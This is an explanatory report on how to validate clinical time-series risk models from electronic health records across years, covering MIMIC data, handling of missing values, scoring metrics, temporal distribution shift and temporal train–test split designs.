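# Validating time-series predictions from electronic health records across years

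## What do clinical time-series models predict, and how are they scored?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record of a patient's measurements, diagnoses, treatments and notes. Hospital staff create it for care and billing, and researchers reuse it. A clinical time series is one patient's measurements and events in time order, usually with irregular spacing and many gaps. Researchers fit statistical and machine-learning models to thousands of these series to estimate, from the first hours of a new patient's record, the probability of a later event such as death, a long stay or sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection). Before anyone relies on that probability, researchers should validate the model by comparing its predictions with what happened to patients whose records were not used to build it. Validation is difficult because models are built on records from past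 years and used in later ones, when the patients, the care and the record software may all have changed.

Much of the research uses MIMIC, a family of public, de-identified databases from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012. The current release of its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 2008 to 2022 and includes 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people.

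### One patient's first day

An invented patient, a 68-year-old woman, enters intensive care with pneumonia at 2 p.m. on a Monday. A bedside monitor tracks her heart rate and blood pressure, which a nurse charts about once an hour. She has blood tests only when a doctor orders them. Her lactate, which tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen, is 3.8 in the first hour and 2.9 in the fourth, and nobody measures it again until the next morning. At 2 p.m. on Tuesday, the prediction time, a model uses all the data recorded since her arrival to estimate a 40% risk of death. The outcome window is the later period in which a death counts as the event, which here runs to the end of her stay in intensive care.

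Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, used this set-up on 21,877 stays from MIMIC-III. They kept only stays of at least 36 hours, so that at least 12 hours lay between the prediction and the death or discharge. Without this gap, the last hours of data could reveal the outcome. For example, if a patient dies at hour 25, the record at hour 24 may already show staff withdrawing treatment. However, this restriction means the model is not trained or tested on patients who die or leave within 36 hours.

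Other papers define the prediction tasks differently. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, set four benchmark tasks on MIMIC-III: predicting risk of death, predicting length of stay, detecting physiological decline, and classifying a patient's conditions. *LLM4EHR* (2026) still uses close variants of all four. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, made predictions just four hours after admission, with a window of 24 hours for the start of invasive ventilation and seven days for sepsis and for death in hospital. Their network used summaries of each period rather than an hourly sequence. *Estimating Missing Data in Temporal Data Streams Using Multi-directional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) uses a rolling version of the task,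 in which the model predicts the risk of death within the next 24 hours at every time step.

These choices determine who counts as a case. About 7% of Guo and colleagues' patients died within the window, while around 30% stayed more than three further days. Two models described as predicting "mortality" may therefore be scored on different problems, so a gap between their results need not mean that one model is better.

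### Filling the gaps

Most models need measurements at regular time intervals. Nestor and colleagues divided the first day into 24 hourly slots and averaged the readings in each. More than 90% of the values were missing across their 181 laboratory and vital-sign variables. A test that doctors order every 12 hours leaves 11 of every 12 slots empty even if staff record every result.

The usual remedy has three parts. The last value carries forward into the empty hours, a flag marks whether anyone measured the variable in that hour, and a counter gives the time since the previous reading. For the invented patient's lactate, the first five hours look like this:

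| Hour | Lactate measured | Value carried forward | Measured this hour | Hours since previous reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | none | 3.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | none | 3.8 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | none | 2.9 | 0 | 1 |

At hour 17 the value is still 2.9, but the flag is 0 and the counter has reached 13. If a variable has not been measured yet, there is no value to carry forward, and a common substitute is the average among the training patients. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016) explain in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* that the flag and the counter are useful because a model cannot otherwise distinguish a filled-in value from a real reading. With three columns per variable, Nestor and colleagues' 181 variables become 543 numbers an hour, or 13,032 for the day.

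Carrying a value forward assumes that the patient has not changed since it was measured, yet the method does well in practice. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, took complete records from a children's intensive-care unit, deleted values to make 300 incomplete versions, and compared six ways of handling the gaps. Carrying values forward came closest to the deleted values and generally gave slightly better predictions than more elaborate imputation. One likely reason is that clinicians also assume a value holds until they expect a change, and then measure again. However, some values in the complete records had been interpolated between real readings, which may have favoured a method that assumes stability.

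Besides marking stale numbers, the flag can reflect a doctor's concern, which is presumably why a doctor had the invented patient's lactate repeated after three hours. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied how test orders relate to survival among 669,452 patients of two Boston hospitals, most of them not in intensive care. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, the mere presence of an order was associated with survival three years later. The hour of the test mattered too, since few people have blood drawn at 4 am unless they are already very ill. Patients with a normal white-cell count taken at 4 am had a three-year survival of 85.4%, against 93.0% for patients with an abnormally low count taken at 4 pm.

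The effect is smaller in intensive care but easy to find. In *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019) used MIMIC-III data to predict death within 30 days of discharge. Their model used only flags for which of 36 laboratory tests a patient had received, not the results, and reached an AUROC of 0.68. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the event above one who does not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

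This makes the flag useful but fragile. If the hospital starts repeating lactate after three hours for everyone, the flag will still read 1 but will no longer indicate that a doctor was worried. More generally, Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, notes that a model built on missingness depends on the reasons for missingness staying the same, and that using the model may itself change them.

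### The models

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of questions, such as "is lactate above 4?", and is trained on a random sample of the patients and inputs. Gradient boosting builds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones, and some versions accept missing values without filling them in. For all three methods, researchers usually flatten the day's measurements into one row, so lactate at hour 4 and lactate at hour 5 are separate inputs.

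A recurrent network goes through the hours in order and updates a running summary after each one. The common designs are the LSTM and the GRU. GRU-D, a GRU variant by Che and colleagues, moves an old reading gradually towards the average at a rate learned for each variable. A transformer processes all the time steps together and learns how much weight to give each step when processing the others.

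Simpler models, such as boosted trees and logistic regression, can compete with sequence models. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) compared a transformer with both on the same blood tests from cancer patients. The transformer's AUROC was 0.11 higher for myelodysplastic syndromes (a group of bone-marrow disorders), 0.04 higher for death from any cause and no higher for kidney disease. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), gradient-boosted trees using only the first 24 hours of data reached an AUROC of about 0.91 for deaths among MIMIC-IV patients from 2017–2019. Most of the comparisons between years include simpler models.

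### Training, validation and test sets

Researchers divide their patients into three groups. They use the training set to fit the model's internal weights and the validation set to choose between versions, such as a small network and a large one. ("Validation" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of this report.) They leave the test set untouched until the end, then use it to compute the published score. Guo and colleagues put 70% of each group of years in the training set, 15% in the validation set and 15% in the test set.

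Studies usually assign patients to training and test sets at random, ignoring the year of care. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multi-task Learning and Multi-task Pre-training* (2020), for example, randomly divided MIMIC-III into 17,500 training patients and 2,188 each for tuning and testing. It split the data by patient so that someone with two admissions could not appear in more than one set. The averages used to fill in missing values and the scales applied to the inputs should also come from the training set alone, or information about the test patients leaks into the model. Random splits remain common. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025), a benchmark, randomly assigns 80% of patients to training and 20% to testing.

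### Scoring ten patients

One outcome cannot show that 40% was the wrong risk for the invented patient, whether she lives or dies, so predictions have to be scored across a group of patients. Suppose the test set has ten patients, and she is patient D.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | died | 0.09 |
| B | 0.60 | survived | 0.36 |
| C | 0.50 | died | 0.25 |
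| D | 0.40 | survived | 0.16 |
| E | 0.30 | died | 0.49 |
| F | 0.20 | survived | 0.04 |
| G | 0.10 | survived | 0.01 |
| H | 0.10 | survived | 0.01 |
| I | 0.05 | survived | 0.0025 |
| J | 0.05 | survived | 0.0025 |
| Total | 3.00 | 3 deaths | 1.415 |

The **AUROC** depends only on the order of the predicted risks. The three patients who died and the seven who survived form 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. Patient A ranks above all seven survivors, C above six and E above five, so the AUROC is (7 + 6 + 5) / 21 = 18/21, or 0.86.

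**Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value** require a threshold at which staff would act. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that choosing the threshold is a medical decision because it weighs false alarms against missed cases. A threshold of 40% means accepting up to three false alarms for every two correct ones. At that threshold, the model flags A, B, C and D.

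- Sensitivity is the share of deaths that the model flagged: 2 of 3, or 67%.
- Specificity is the share of survivors that it left unflagged: 5 of 7, or 71%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who died: 2 of 4, or 50%.

A nurse who responds to an alarm cares most about the positive predictive value, which depends heavily on how common the event is. Suppose the sensitivity and specificity stay the same but 70 patients in 1,000 die, about the rate in Guo and colleagues' data. The model flags about 47 of those who die and 266 of those who survive, so the positive predictive value falls from 50% to 15%. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which many papers report beside AUROC, summarises positive predictive value against sensitivity over all thresholds and also changes with the event rate.

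The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with death as 1 and survival as 0. Here it is 1.415 / 10 = 0.14, and lower is better. The score means little without a baseline, because it depends on the death rate. Giving all ten patients the average risk of 30% would score 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the model cuts the error by about a third. With a death rate of 7%, giving every patient the average risk would score 0.065, which looks excellent even though those predictions don't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

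**Calibration.** Predicted risks should agree with observed frequencies. For example, among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have the event (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, *Calibration*, 2019). The ten patients' predicted risks add up to 3.0 expected deaths, and three patients died, so the average is right. The five highest risks average 50%, and three of those five patients died (60%). The five lowest average 10%, and none of those patients died. The true risks might be more spread out than the model's, but with ten patients this is guesswork. A precise calibration curve needs at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without. Two numbers often summarise the curve. The intercept is above 0 when the predicted risks are too low overall and below 0 when they are too high. The slope is ideally 1 and is lower when the predicted risks are too extreme.

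A paper that reports only AUROC can miss errors in the size of the predicted risks. If every risk in the table is halved, the order of the patients does not change, so the AUROC is still 0.86. But the predicted number of deaths falls to 1.5, when three occurred, and the Brier score worsens to 0.19. The highest risk is now 35%, so no patient reaches the threshold and sensitivity drops to zero.

**Net benefit** takes the consequences of mistakes into account. It is the number of correct alarms per patient minus the number of false alarms per patient, with the false alarms weighted by the odds of the threshold. Here that gives 2/10 − (2/10 × 0.4/0.6) = 0.07. Flagging nobody scores 0 and flagging everybody scores −0.17, so the original model does better than either at this threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot and a measure such as net benefit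 together, along with a plot of the predicted risks for each outcome.

All these scores describe only the patients in the test set. After a random split, those patients come from the same mix of years as the training patients. Random splits are common with public MIMIC data partly because the curators shift each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy, which hides the exact year of care. Nestor and colleagues obtained the true years under a special agreement. Their random forest, using raw measurements, had an AUROC of 0.82 when the years were shuffled, but an average of 0.76 when they tested each year's patients with a model trained only on earlier years. A score from mixed years may therefore not hold for next year's patients.

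## Why do records from different years break the assumption behind ordinary testing?

A score on held-out patients is useful only as an estimate of how the model will do on future patients. The accuracy of that estimate depends on where both groups of patients come from. If X is everything the model reads about a case and Y is the outcome (for example, 1 for death and 0 for survival), their joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome. The IID ("independent and identically distributed") assumption is that all training and test cases come independently from one unchanging P(X,Y). In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, a study of insurance claims, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) call this a strong assumption and point out that real clinical data can violate it.

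To see what the assumption does, let f(X) be the model's prediction and L(f(X),Y) the penalty for making it when the outcome is Y, such as the squared error. A hospital wants to know the first of these two quantities and can compute only the second:

- Error on future patients: R_future = the expected value of L(f(X),Y) when (X,Y) comes from P_future
- Score on m test cases: R_test = (1/m) × the sum of L(f(x),y) over those cases

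If the m test cases come from P, the score on average equals the expected penalty under P. If they are also independent, the score's typical distance from that value is proportional to 1/√m, so a test set four times as large halves the distance. Neither result applies to future cases unless P_future is the same as P.

A random split draws training and test cases from the same blend of years, P_mix = Σ w_t P_t, where P_t is the distribution in year t and w_t is that year's share of the records. The score therefore estimates the model's error on another sample from that blend, not its error on patients the hospital will admit later. The two errors might still agree, for instance if the only things that change are inputs the model ignores, but the test can't show whether they do. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue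 that the test data should relate to the training data as the data in clinical use will.

### Cases that are not independent

Hospitals often see the same people repeatedly. The hospital-wide part of MIMIC-IV holds 546,028 stays by 223,452 people, or about 2.4 stays per person, according to Johnson and colleagues. Making repeated predictions for each person adds many more rows. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) allowed one prediction per patient per month and averaged 34 rows per patient.

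Wilimitis and Walsh (2023) warn in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* that if researchers split health records by row instead of by patient, a model may score well simply by recognising patients from its training set.

Splitting by patient prevents this, but rows from the same patient are still not independent, which makes the score less precise. In a test set of 1,000 patients with 34 rows each, if the model's errors on two rows from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 34,000 rows carry about as much information as 34,000 / (1 + 33 × 0.5) ≈ 1,940 independent ones. A confidence interval that ignores this is about four times too narrow.

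Records from different patients are not fully independent either. Debray, Collins and colleagues note in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (2023) that people treated at the same centre share providers and care processes, so their records tend to be more alike than those of people treated elsewhere. Their checklist is mainly about differences between centres, regions and studies, but the same reasoning applies to patients on one ward in the same month. Two patients who arrive in March 2012 are treated by the same nurses, under the same rules about when to repeat a lactate test. A random split often puts one of them in the training set and the other in the test set, so the model is trained on data from the same conditions in which it is tested.

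### Distributions that change

Suppose every patient were independent of every other. The IID assumption would still fail if P_t(X,Y) differed from year to year, which is what temporal shift means. To describe what has changed, researchers split the joint distribution into two factors. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the two equivalent ways of doing so:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

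P(X) is the mix of inputs, P(Y|X) is the risk of the event for a patient with given inputs, P(Y) is the event rate, and P(X|Y) describes what patients with and without the event look like. Each textbook type of shift changes one factor in a pair, either P(X) and P(Y|X) or P(Y) and P(X|Y), while the other stays fixed.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The risk at given inputs | A ward admits older patients, but patients of a given age and condition do as well as before |
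| Concept shift | The risk at given inputs | The mix of inputs | A new drug saves some patients who would have died with the same readings |
| Label shift | The event rate | What patients with and without the event look like | Sepsis becomes rarer but produces the same signs |

Sources classify these shifts differently. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, list a fourth type, in which the event rate holds steady while P(X|Y) changes, for example because new imaging equipment makes the same disease look different. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) also counts this as concept shift in problems where the outcome causes the inputs. The direction of cause also affects which type is plausible. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends assuming label shift when the outcome produces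 the inputs, as diseases produce symptoms. That assumption suits the detection of sepsis that has already begun, but it suits the prediction of death less well, because a death cannot cause a lactate result measured days earlier.

### The same fall in the event rate, with different results

A model flags patients for a doctor's attention with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. In the training years 10% of patients have the event, but later only 5% do. The table shows results for 1,000 patients, with the flag as the only input, so X is either "flagged" or "not flagged".

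| | Event rate 10% | Event rate 5%, label shift | Event rate 5%, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the event | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged, with the event | 80 | 40 | 27 |
| Flagged, without the event | 90 | 95 | 31 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 55% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 97% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 30% | 47% |

Under label shift, patients with the event look the same as before, and so do patients without it, so sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. The positive predictive value still falls when the event rate falls, as it did for the ten-patient model. Here it drops from 80/170 (47%) to 40/135 (30%).

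Under covariate shift, the risk stays at 47% among flagged patients and 2.4% among the rest, so each flag is as reliable as before. The event rate falls because fewer patients have the readings that trigger a flag, and the model now misses almost half of the events. A hospital that knows only that its death rate has halved cannot tell which kind of shift has happened.

The example also shows that the type of shift depends partly on how the change is described. In the label-shift column, the share of patients flagged falls from 17% to 13.5%, and the risk among flagged patients also falls. When the joint distribution is factorised as P(X)P(Y|X), a pure label shift therefore changes both terms.

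### Changes in which values are missing

Sometimes the patient population stays the same and only what gets recorded changes. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) treat this as a separate type of distribution shift, called missingness shift, in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*. They represent the complete inputs as X and use a mask ξ that is 1 for each recorded value and 0 for each missing one. The model receives X × ξ. Missingness shift occurs when the joint distribution of complete inputs and labels, P(X,Y), is the same in both periods but the distribution of the mask differs.

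The motivating case came from a regional healthcare provider. Only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 had a record of vaccination, although public data put the true share in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many had presumably been vaccinated at pharmacies or stadiums that didn't report the doses to the provider. If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly without any change in anyone's health.

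Flagging missing values helps, within limits. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton prove that missingness shift reduces to covariate shift if the model receives these flags as input and values go missing either at random or for reasons that are fully recorded. The best prediction for a given record then stays the same. Without the flags, missingness shift is neither covariate shift nor label shift, and an old model can do worse than always predicting the same value. In intensive care, the reasons are probably not all recorded, since a doctor's worry can prompt a test but does not appear in the record.

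In one example, two columns hold the same useful measurement. In the training data, the first column is almost always blank and the second almost always filled, while in the later data the reverse is true. The best linear model for the training data puts all its weight on the second column, so on the later data it does no better than predicting the average for everyone. Something close to this happened at the MIMIC hospital.

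### What changes in a hospital

In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess replaced its intensive-care record software, Philips CareVue, with a system called MetaVision, and every charted measurement got a new identifier. MIMIC's documentation page for *D_ITEMS* lists heart rate as item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision. If a model trained on CareVue records treats each item as a separate input, heart rate is missing for every later patient. The usual gap-filling then replaces item 211 with the training average for every patient and every hour, while the real readings arrive in a column that was empty throughout training. Adding flags for missing values doesn't help, because no training patient had a value in item 220045 for the model to learn from. Such models lost much of their accuracy after the change, even though patients' heart rates were much the same as before. *dashi* (2026), which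 describes a software library for tracking shifts in data, reports a similar break in written records of emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain, where the dispatch service changed its protocols and its storage system at the end of 2014.

In October 2015 US healthcare moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the code list for diagnoses. The number of codes rose from about 13,000 to about 68,000, so one old code often corresponds to several new ones. Official tables translate between the versions, but Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of the diagnosis codes have complicated translations and 3% have none. Even after translating every old code in their insurance claims, they found that some categories, including chronic ischaemic heart disease, appeared about twice as often or more after the switch, although heart disease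 itself had not doubled. Their models also lost accuracy around this date.

A data collector can also add a variable and later drop it. From 1983 until 1988, US cancer registries used a scheme called EOD 4 to record how far a tumour had spread, and then used EOD 10 until 2003. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) connects these dates with jumps and falls in the accuracy of models that predict five-year survival from registry entries, not from time series. An informative new variable improves a model while it is available, but it also makes the model rely less on older inputs, so losing the variable does more harm to the predictions.

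Changes in treatment alter P(Y|X) directly. If a new drug halves deaths among patients with a lactate above 4, a model trained before its introduction will overestimate the risk for those patients, although their readings look the same. Changes in payment rules can similarly alter what care people receive. In Ji and colleagues' claims data, the share of patients who had an inpatient consultation in the following three months fell from 0.52% to 0.35% in 2019. Among patients with congestive heart failure it fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, so heart failure went from a strong predictor of a consultation to a weak one. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, which had stopped paying for these consultations.

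Testing habits change less noticeably. Nestor and colleagues found that one blood-pressure item in MIMIC-III became much more frequent in 2004, with no software change to account for it. The best recent evidence is mixed on whether such habits are stable enough for a model to use. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, predicted death in hospital from summaries of the first 48 hours in intensive care. Pike trained two models on 7,762 patients from the MetaVision years of MIMIC-III. One used the latest values and their trends and variability, and the other also used when and how often measurements were taken.

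The timing information raised the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.876 for 21,682 patients treated at the same Boston hospital from 2013 onwards. It gave no clear benefit for 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals, where the AUROC was 0.819 without it and 0.818 with it. Habits at the Boston hospital therefore seem to have been steady enough in those years for the timing information to remain useful there.

A further experiment by Pike suggests that a new rota for blood tests at one hospital could worsen the predictions of a model that relies on timing, even if staff took just as many samples. Pike kept the same number of measurements each time, about a quarter of each patient's total, and varied only which ones. Keeping measurements spread across the 48 hours, instead of a random selection, improved the log loss (a score that penalises confident mistakes) by 0.043 for the model with timing information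 and by 0.007 for the model without it.

Outcomes change when experts redefine them. Butler and colleagues give the example of sepsis, whose definition moved from signs of inflammation (Sepsis-2) to signs of failing organs (Sepsis-3). A patient can meet one definition and not the other, so a model trained on the old labels predicts something slightly different from what the new labels record. Ji and colleagues found a less visible change in the estimated glomerular filtration rate, a measure of kidney function that laboratories calculate from a blood test. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories in their data switched formulas and began reporting the result under a new name. A model from 2017 could correctly predict that a patient's kidney function would be low and still be scored as wrong, because the low result was recorded under the new name. When Ji and colleagues merged the different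 versions into one outcome, its frequency stayed between 2.5% and 3.1% over the years, so the patients' kidney function had not changed much.

COVID-19 changed which patients were in hospital. Ji and colleagues report that a sepsis alert at the University of Michigan Hospital began giving false warnings in April 2020 as the patient population changed, and the hospital switched it off. People without COVID-19 also used care differently. Ji and colleagues compared April to December 2020 with the same months of 2019 and found that 781 inputs had changed in frequency. Visits to doctors' offices and emergency departments fell. Diabetes claims also fell, while prescriptions for metformin, a common diabetes drug, rose, which suggests that people were as ill as before but saw doctors less. The lack of a recent diabetes claim was therefore weaker evidence of health in 2020 than in 2019.

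### Why the types come mixed

Hardly any of these cases fits a single row of the table of shifts. Within weeks, the pandemic changed who came to hospital, which tests they had, how likely they were to die and how staff coded their illness. COVID-19 did not have its own diagnosis code until April 2020, and Butler and colleagues note that staff recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. They think most shifts in healthcare are joint shifts, in which several factors change together. One reason is that many causes act on something the record does not contain, such as how ill patients are when their family doctor refers them. A change in that affects both the readings and the outcomes.

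*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, 2025) shows such a mixture in 239,246 MIMIC-IV admissions between 2008 and 2019. The inputs were demographic details and broad groups of diagnosis and procedure codes, not time series. The years fell into two clusters, one before and one after the change to ICD-10. The frequency of the code groups differed between the clusters (covariate shift), and so did the link between some groups and death (concept shift). The death rate was stable, so a hospital that monitored only mortality would have missed both shifts.

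Separating a mixture of shifts using data alone is difficult. Ji and colleagues argue that with more than 15,000 possible inputs, there are too few patients for each combination to estimate P(Y|X) directly. Even correctly identifying the type of statistical shift may not show how to fix it. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the distribution of the inputs is visibly different. The standard correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones, does not help because the monitors at the two hospitals give different readings for the same patient. The solution is to recalibrate the measurements.

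### Sudden, gradual and seasonal change

The causes also differ in timing. A software replacement or a new code list changes every record after a known date. A model can perform well for years and then fail within a month, and a test that uses only earlier records will not detect the problem. Other changes build up over time. Lee and colleagues plotted the recorded rates of high blood pressure, back pain and several other conditions and found slow changes that would matter only after several years. A test on the next year alone may find almost no loss of performance from this kind of drift.

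Seasonal changes recur each year. Respiratory infections fill wards in winter, and in the national COVID-19 data that Zhou, Chen and Lipton used, the number of hospital patients rose and fell with each surge. If a model is trained on data from January to June and tested on data from July to December, the patients will differ, but part of that difference will reverse by the following spring. Researchers can avoid mistaking seasonal changes for a lasting shift by training on whole years.

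Telling a sudden change from a gradual one requires accurate dates, which public data often lack. MIMIC-IV places each patient only within a three-year period, so researchers who want single years have to approximate them. In Fernández-Narro's analysis, the ICD change of October 2015 appears in 2014. Fernández-Narro warns that the approximation may make the change look sharper than it was, although an analysis by three-year periods led to the same main conclusions. In Zhou, Chen and Lipton's MIMIC results, accuracy looked fairly stable over time, but they suspect that uncertain dates had the opposite effect and smoothed out some of the changes.

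## How is a test across years set up?

In a temporal split, researchers train a model on earlier years and test it on later ones. This requires each patient's year of care, which the public databases hide or give only approximately.

### Recovering the year

*MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) explains that the random date shifts place every patient somewhere between 2100 and 2200 but preserve the time between events, the hour, the weekday and roughly the season. Two patients with records dated 2130 may therefore have been in hospital ten years apart. Some records carry a CareVue or MetaVision label, so researchers can roughly separate the years before the 2008 software change from those after it. To identify single years, they need a special agreement like the one Nestor and colleagues obtained.

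MIMIC-IV contains approximate dates, which the MIT Laboratory for Computational Physiology's *MIMIC-IV Database Release* (2020) listed among the main changes from MIMIC-III. Each patient has an anchor year, which is a shifted year such as 2153, and an anchor-year group, which is the range of three real years that the anchor year could stand for. To date an admission, count the years between it and the anchor year, then move the range by the same number:

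possible real years = anchor-year group + (shifted admission year − anchor year)

MIMIC's documentation uses the example of a patient with anchor year 2153 and group 2008–2010. The rule gives these dates for that patient's admissions:

| Admission year in the database | Years after the anchor | Possible real years | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2153 | 0 | 2008–2010 | 2009 |
| 2154 | 1 | 2009–2011 | 2010 |
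| 2155 | 2 | 2010–2012 | 2011 |
| 2160 | 7 | 2015–2017 | 2016 |

The current release, version 3.1, has five groups: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016, 2017–2019 and 2020–2022. Johnson and colleagues added the stays from 2020 to 2022 in July 2024, so the data in studies of earlier versions end in 2019.

Researchers who want single years can use the midpoint, as Zhou, Chen and Lipton did. The true year may be one earlier or later, so the order of two patients is certain only if their midpoints are at least three years apart. This method also assigns far more patients to 2009, 2012, 2015 and 2018 than to the years between.

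Using the three-year groups avoids this false precision. Guo and colleagues randomly picked one stay per patient from those within the patient's group, so each stay is in the right period. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* assigns each stay to its patient's group, although a few stays may belong to a neighbouring year.

The columns are easy to misread. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) describes the anchor year as the real year of admission and orders MIMIC-IV admissions by it. If the analysis followed that description, it sorted patients largely by a random number, and its temporal split was close to random.

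Another popular database, eICU, can't support a test across years because it covers only patients discharged in 2014 or 2015 (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2019, *eICU Collaborative Research Database*). Researchers use its records from 208 US hospitals to test whether a model works in other hospitals.

### How often researchers test over time

Zhou, Chen and Lipton checked all 23 papers from the 2022 Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning, which covers machine learning for health. None clearly tested a model over time. Twenty-one split the data without regard to date, and the other two did not make their method clear. Of the first 20 papers from the 2021 conference, one split the data by time. Of 14 papers in the journal *Radiology* that trained or tested a model, 13 split the data without regard to date and one did not explain its split.

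Two newer reviews, both from 2026, cover narrower fields. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* found no temporal split in any of ten studies. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* found that nine of 32 studies used one. The share may be higher in the second review because predicting how crowded a department will be is a forecasting problem.

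Hidden dates only partly explain why some studies don't split their data by year. MIMIC-IV has included year groups since 2020, yet *Representation Before Training* (2026) and *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) still divide its patients without regard to year. Both keep all of a patient's stays in the same set.

### The main designs

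Let D_t be the records from year t, with years numbered from 1 (the earliest) to T (the latest). The designs differ in which years they use for training and which for testing.

| Design | Training data | Test data | Practice it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff | D_1 to D_c | D_(c+1) to D_T, pooled | One launch, judged by one score |
| Train once | D_1 to D_c | Each later year separately | A model that nobody updates |
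| Prior year only | D_(t−1) | D_t, for each t | Yearly retraining on the newest data |
| Full history | D_1 to D_(t−1) | D_t, for each t | Yearly retraining on everything |
| Sliding window | D_(t−W) to D_(t−1) | D_t, for each t | Yearly retraining on the last W years |
| Years as folds | Every year except t | D_t, for each t | None, since training includes later years |

*Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026) includes a single-cutoff test, which orders patients by admission time and holds out the last 20%. This test is quick to run, but a single score for the whole later period can hide the fact that a model performs well in the first year but poorly in the third.

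The event-graph study uses a fuller setup. It splits MIMIC-IV patients from 2008–2016 into 14,172 for training, 3,037 for validation and 3,038 for an in-distribution test, which uses held-out patients from the training years. It also runs two out-of-distribution tests on patients from years not used in training, with 6,142 from 2017–2019 and 4,753 from 2020–2022. The in-distribution score is the baseline for the scores from later years.

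*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for changes over time in several fields, summarises a model's performance in the later periods by its mean and minimum across those periods. A model with AUROCs of 0.84, 0.83 and 0.73 has a mean of 0.80 and a minimum of 0.73. The minimum is a useful warning, but it tends to be too pessimistic when the test periods contain little data, because chance alone will lower one of the scores.

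The two medical tasks in *Wild-Time* use lists of diagnosis and treatment codes from MIMIC-IV, not time series. Models are trained on data from 2008–2013 and tested on the later groups. Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which performance fell substantially over time, so their results can't show how common such falls are.

Nestor and colleagues compared three designs on MIMIC-III. In the train-once design, they trained on 2001–2002 and tested on every year from 2003 to 2012. To test on 2006, for example, they trained on 2005 alone in the prior-year design and on 2001–2005 in the full-history design.

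The full history is both older and larger than the recent window, so comparing the last two designs mixes the effects of age and size. Zhou, Chen and Lipton separate these effects by also training on a random sample of the full history that is the same size as the window. If a model trained on the sample performs as well as one trained on the window, the age of the data matters little. If a model trained on the full history outperforms both, its advantage probably comes from the amount of data.

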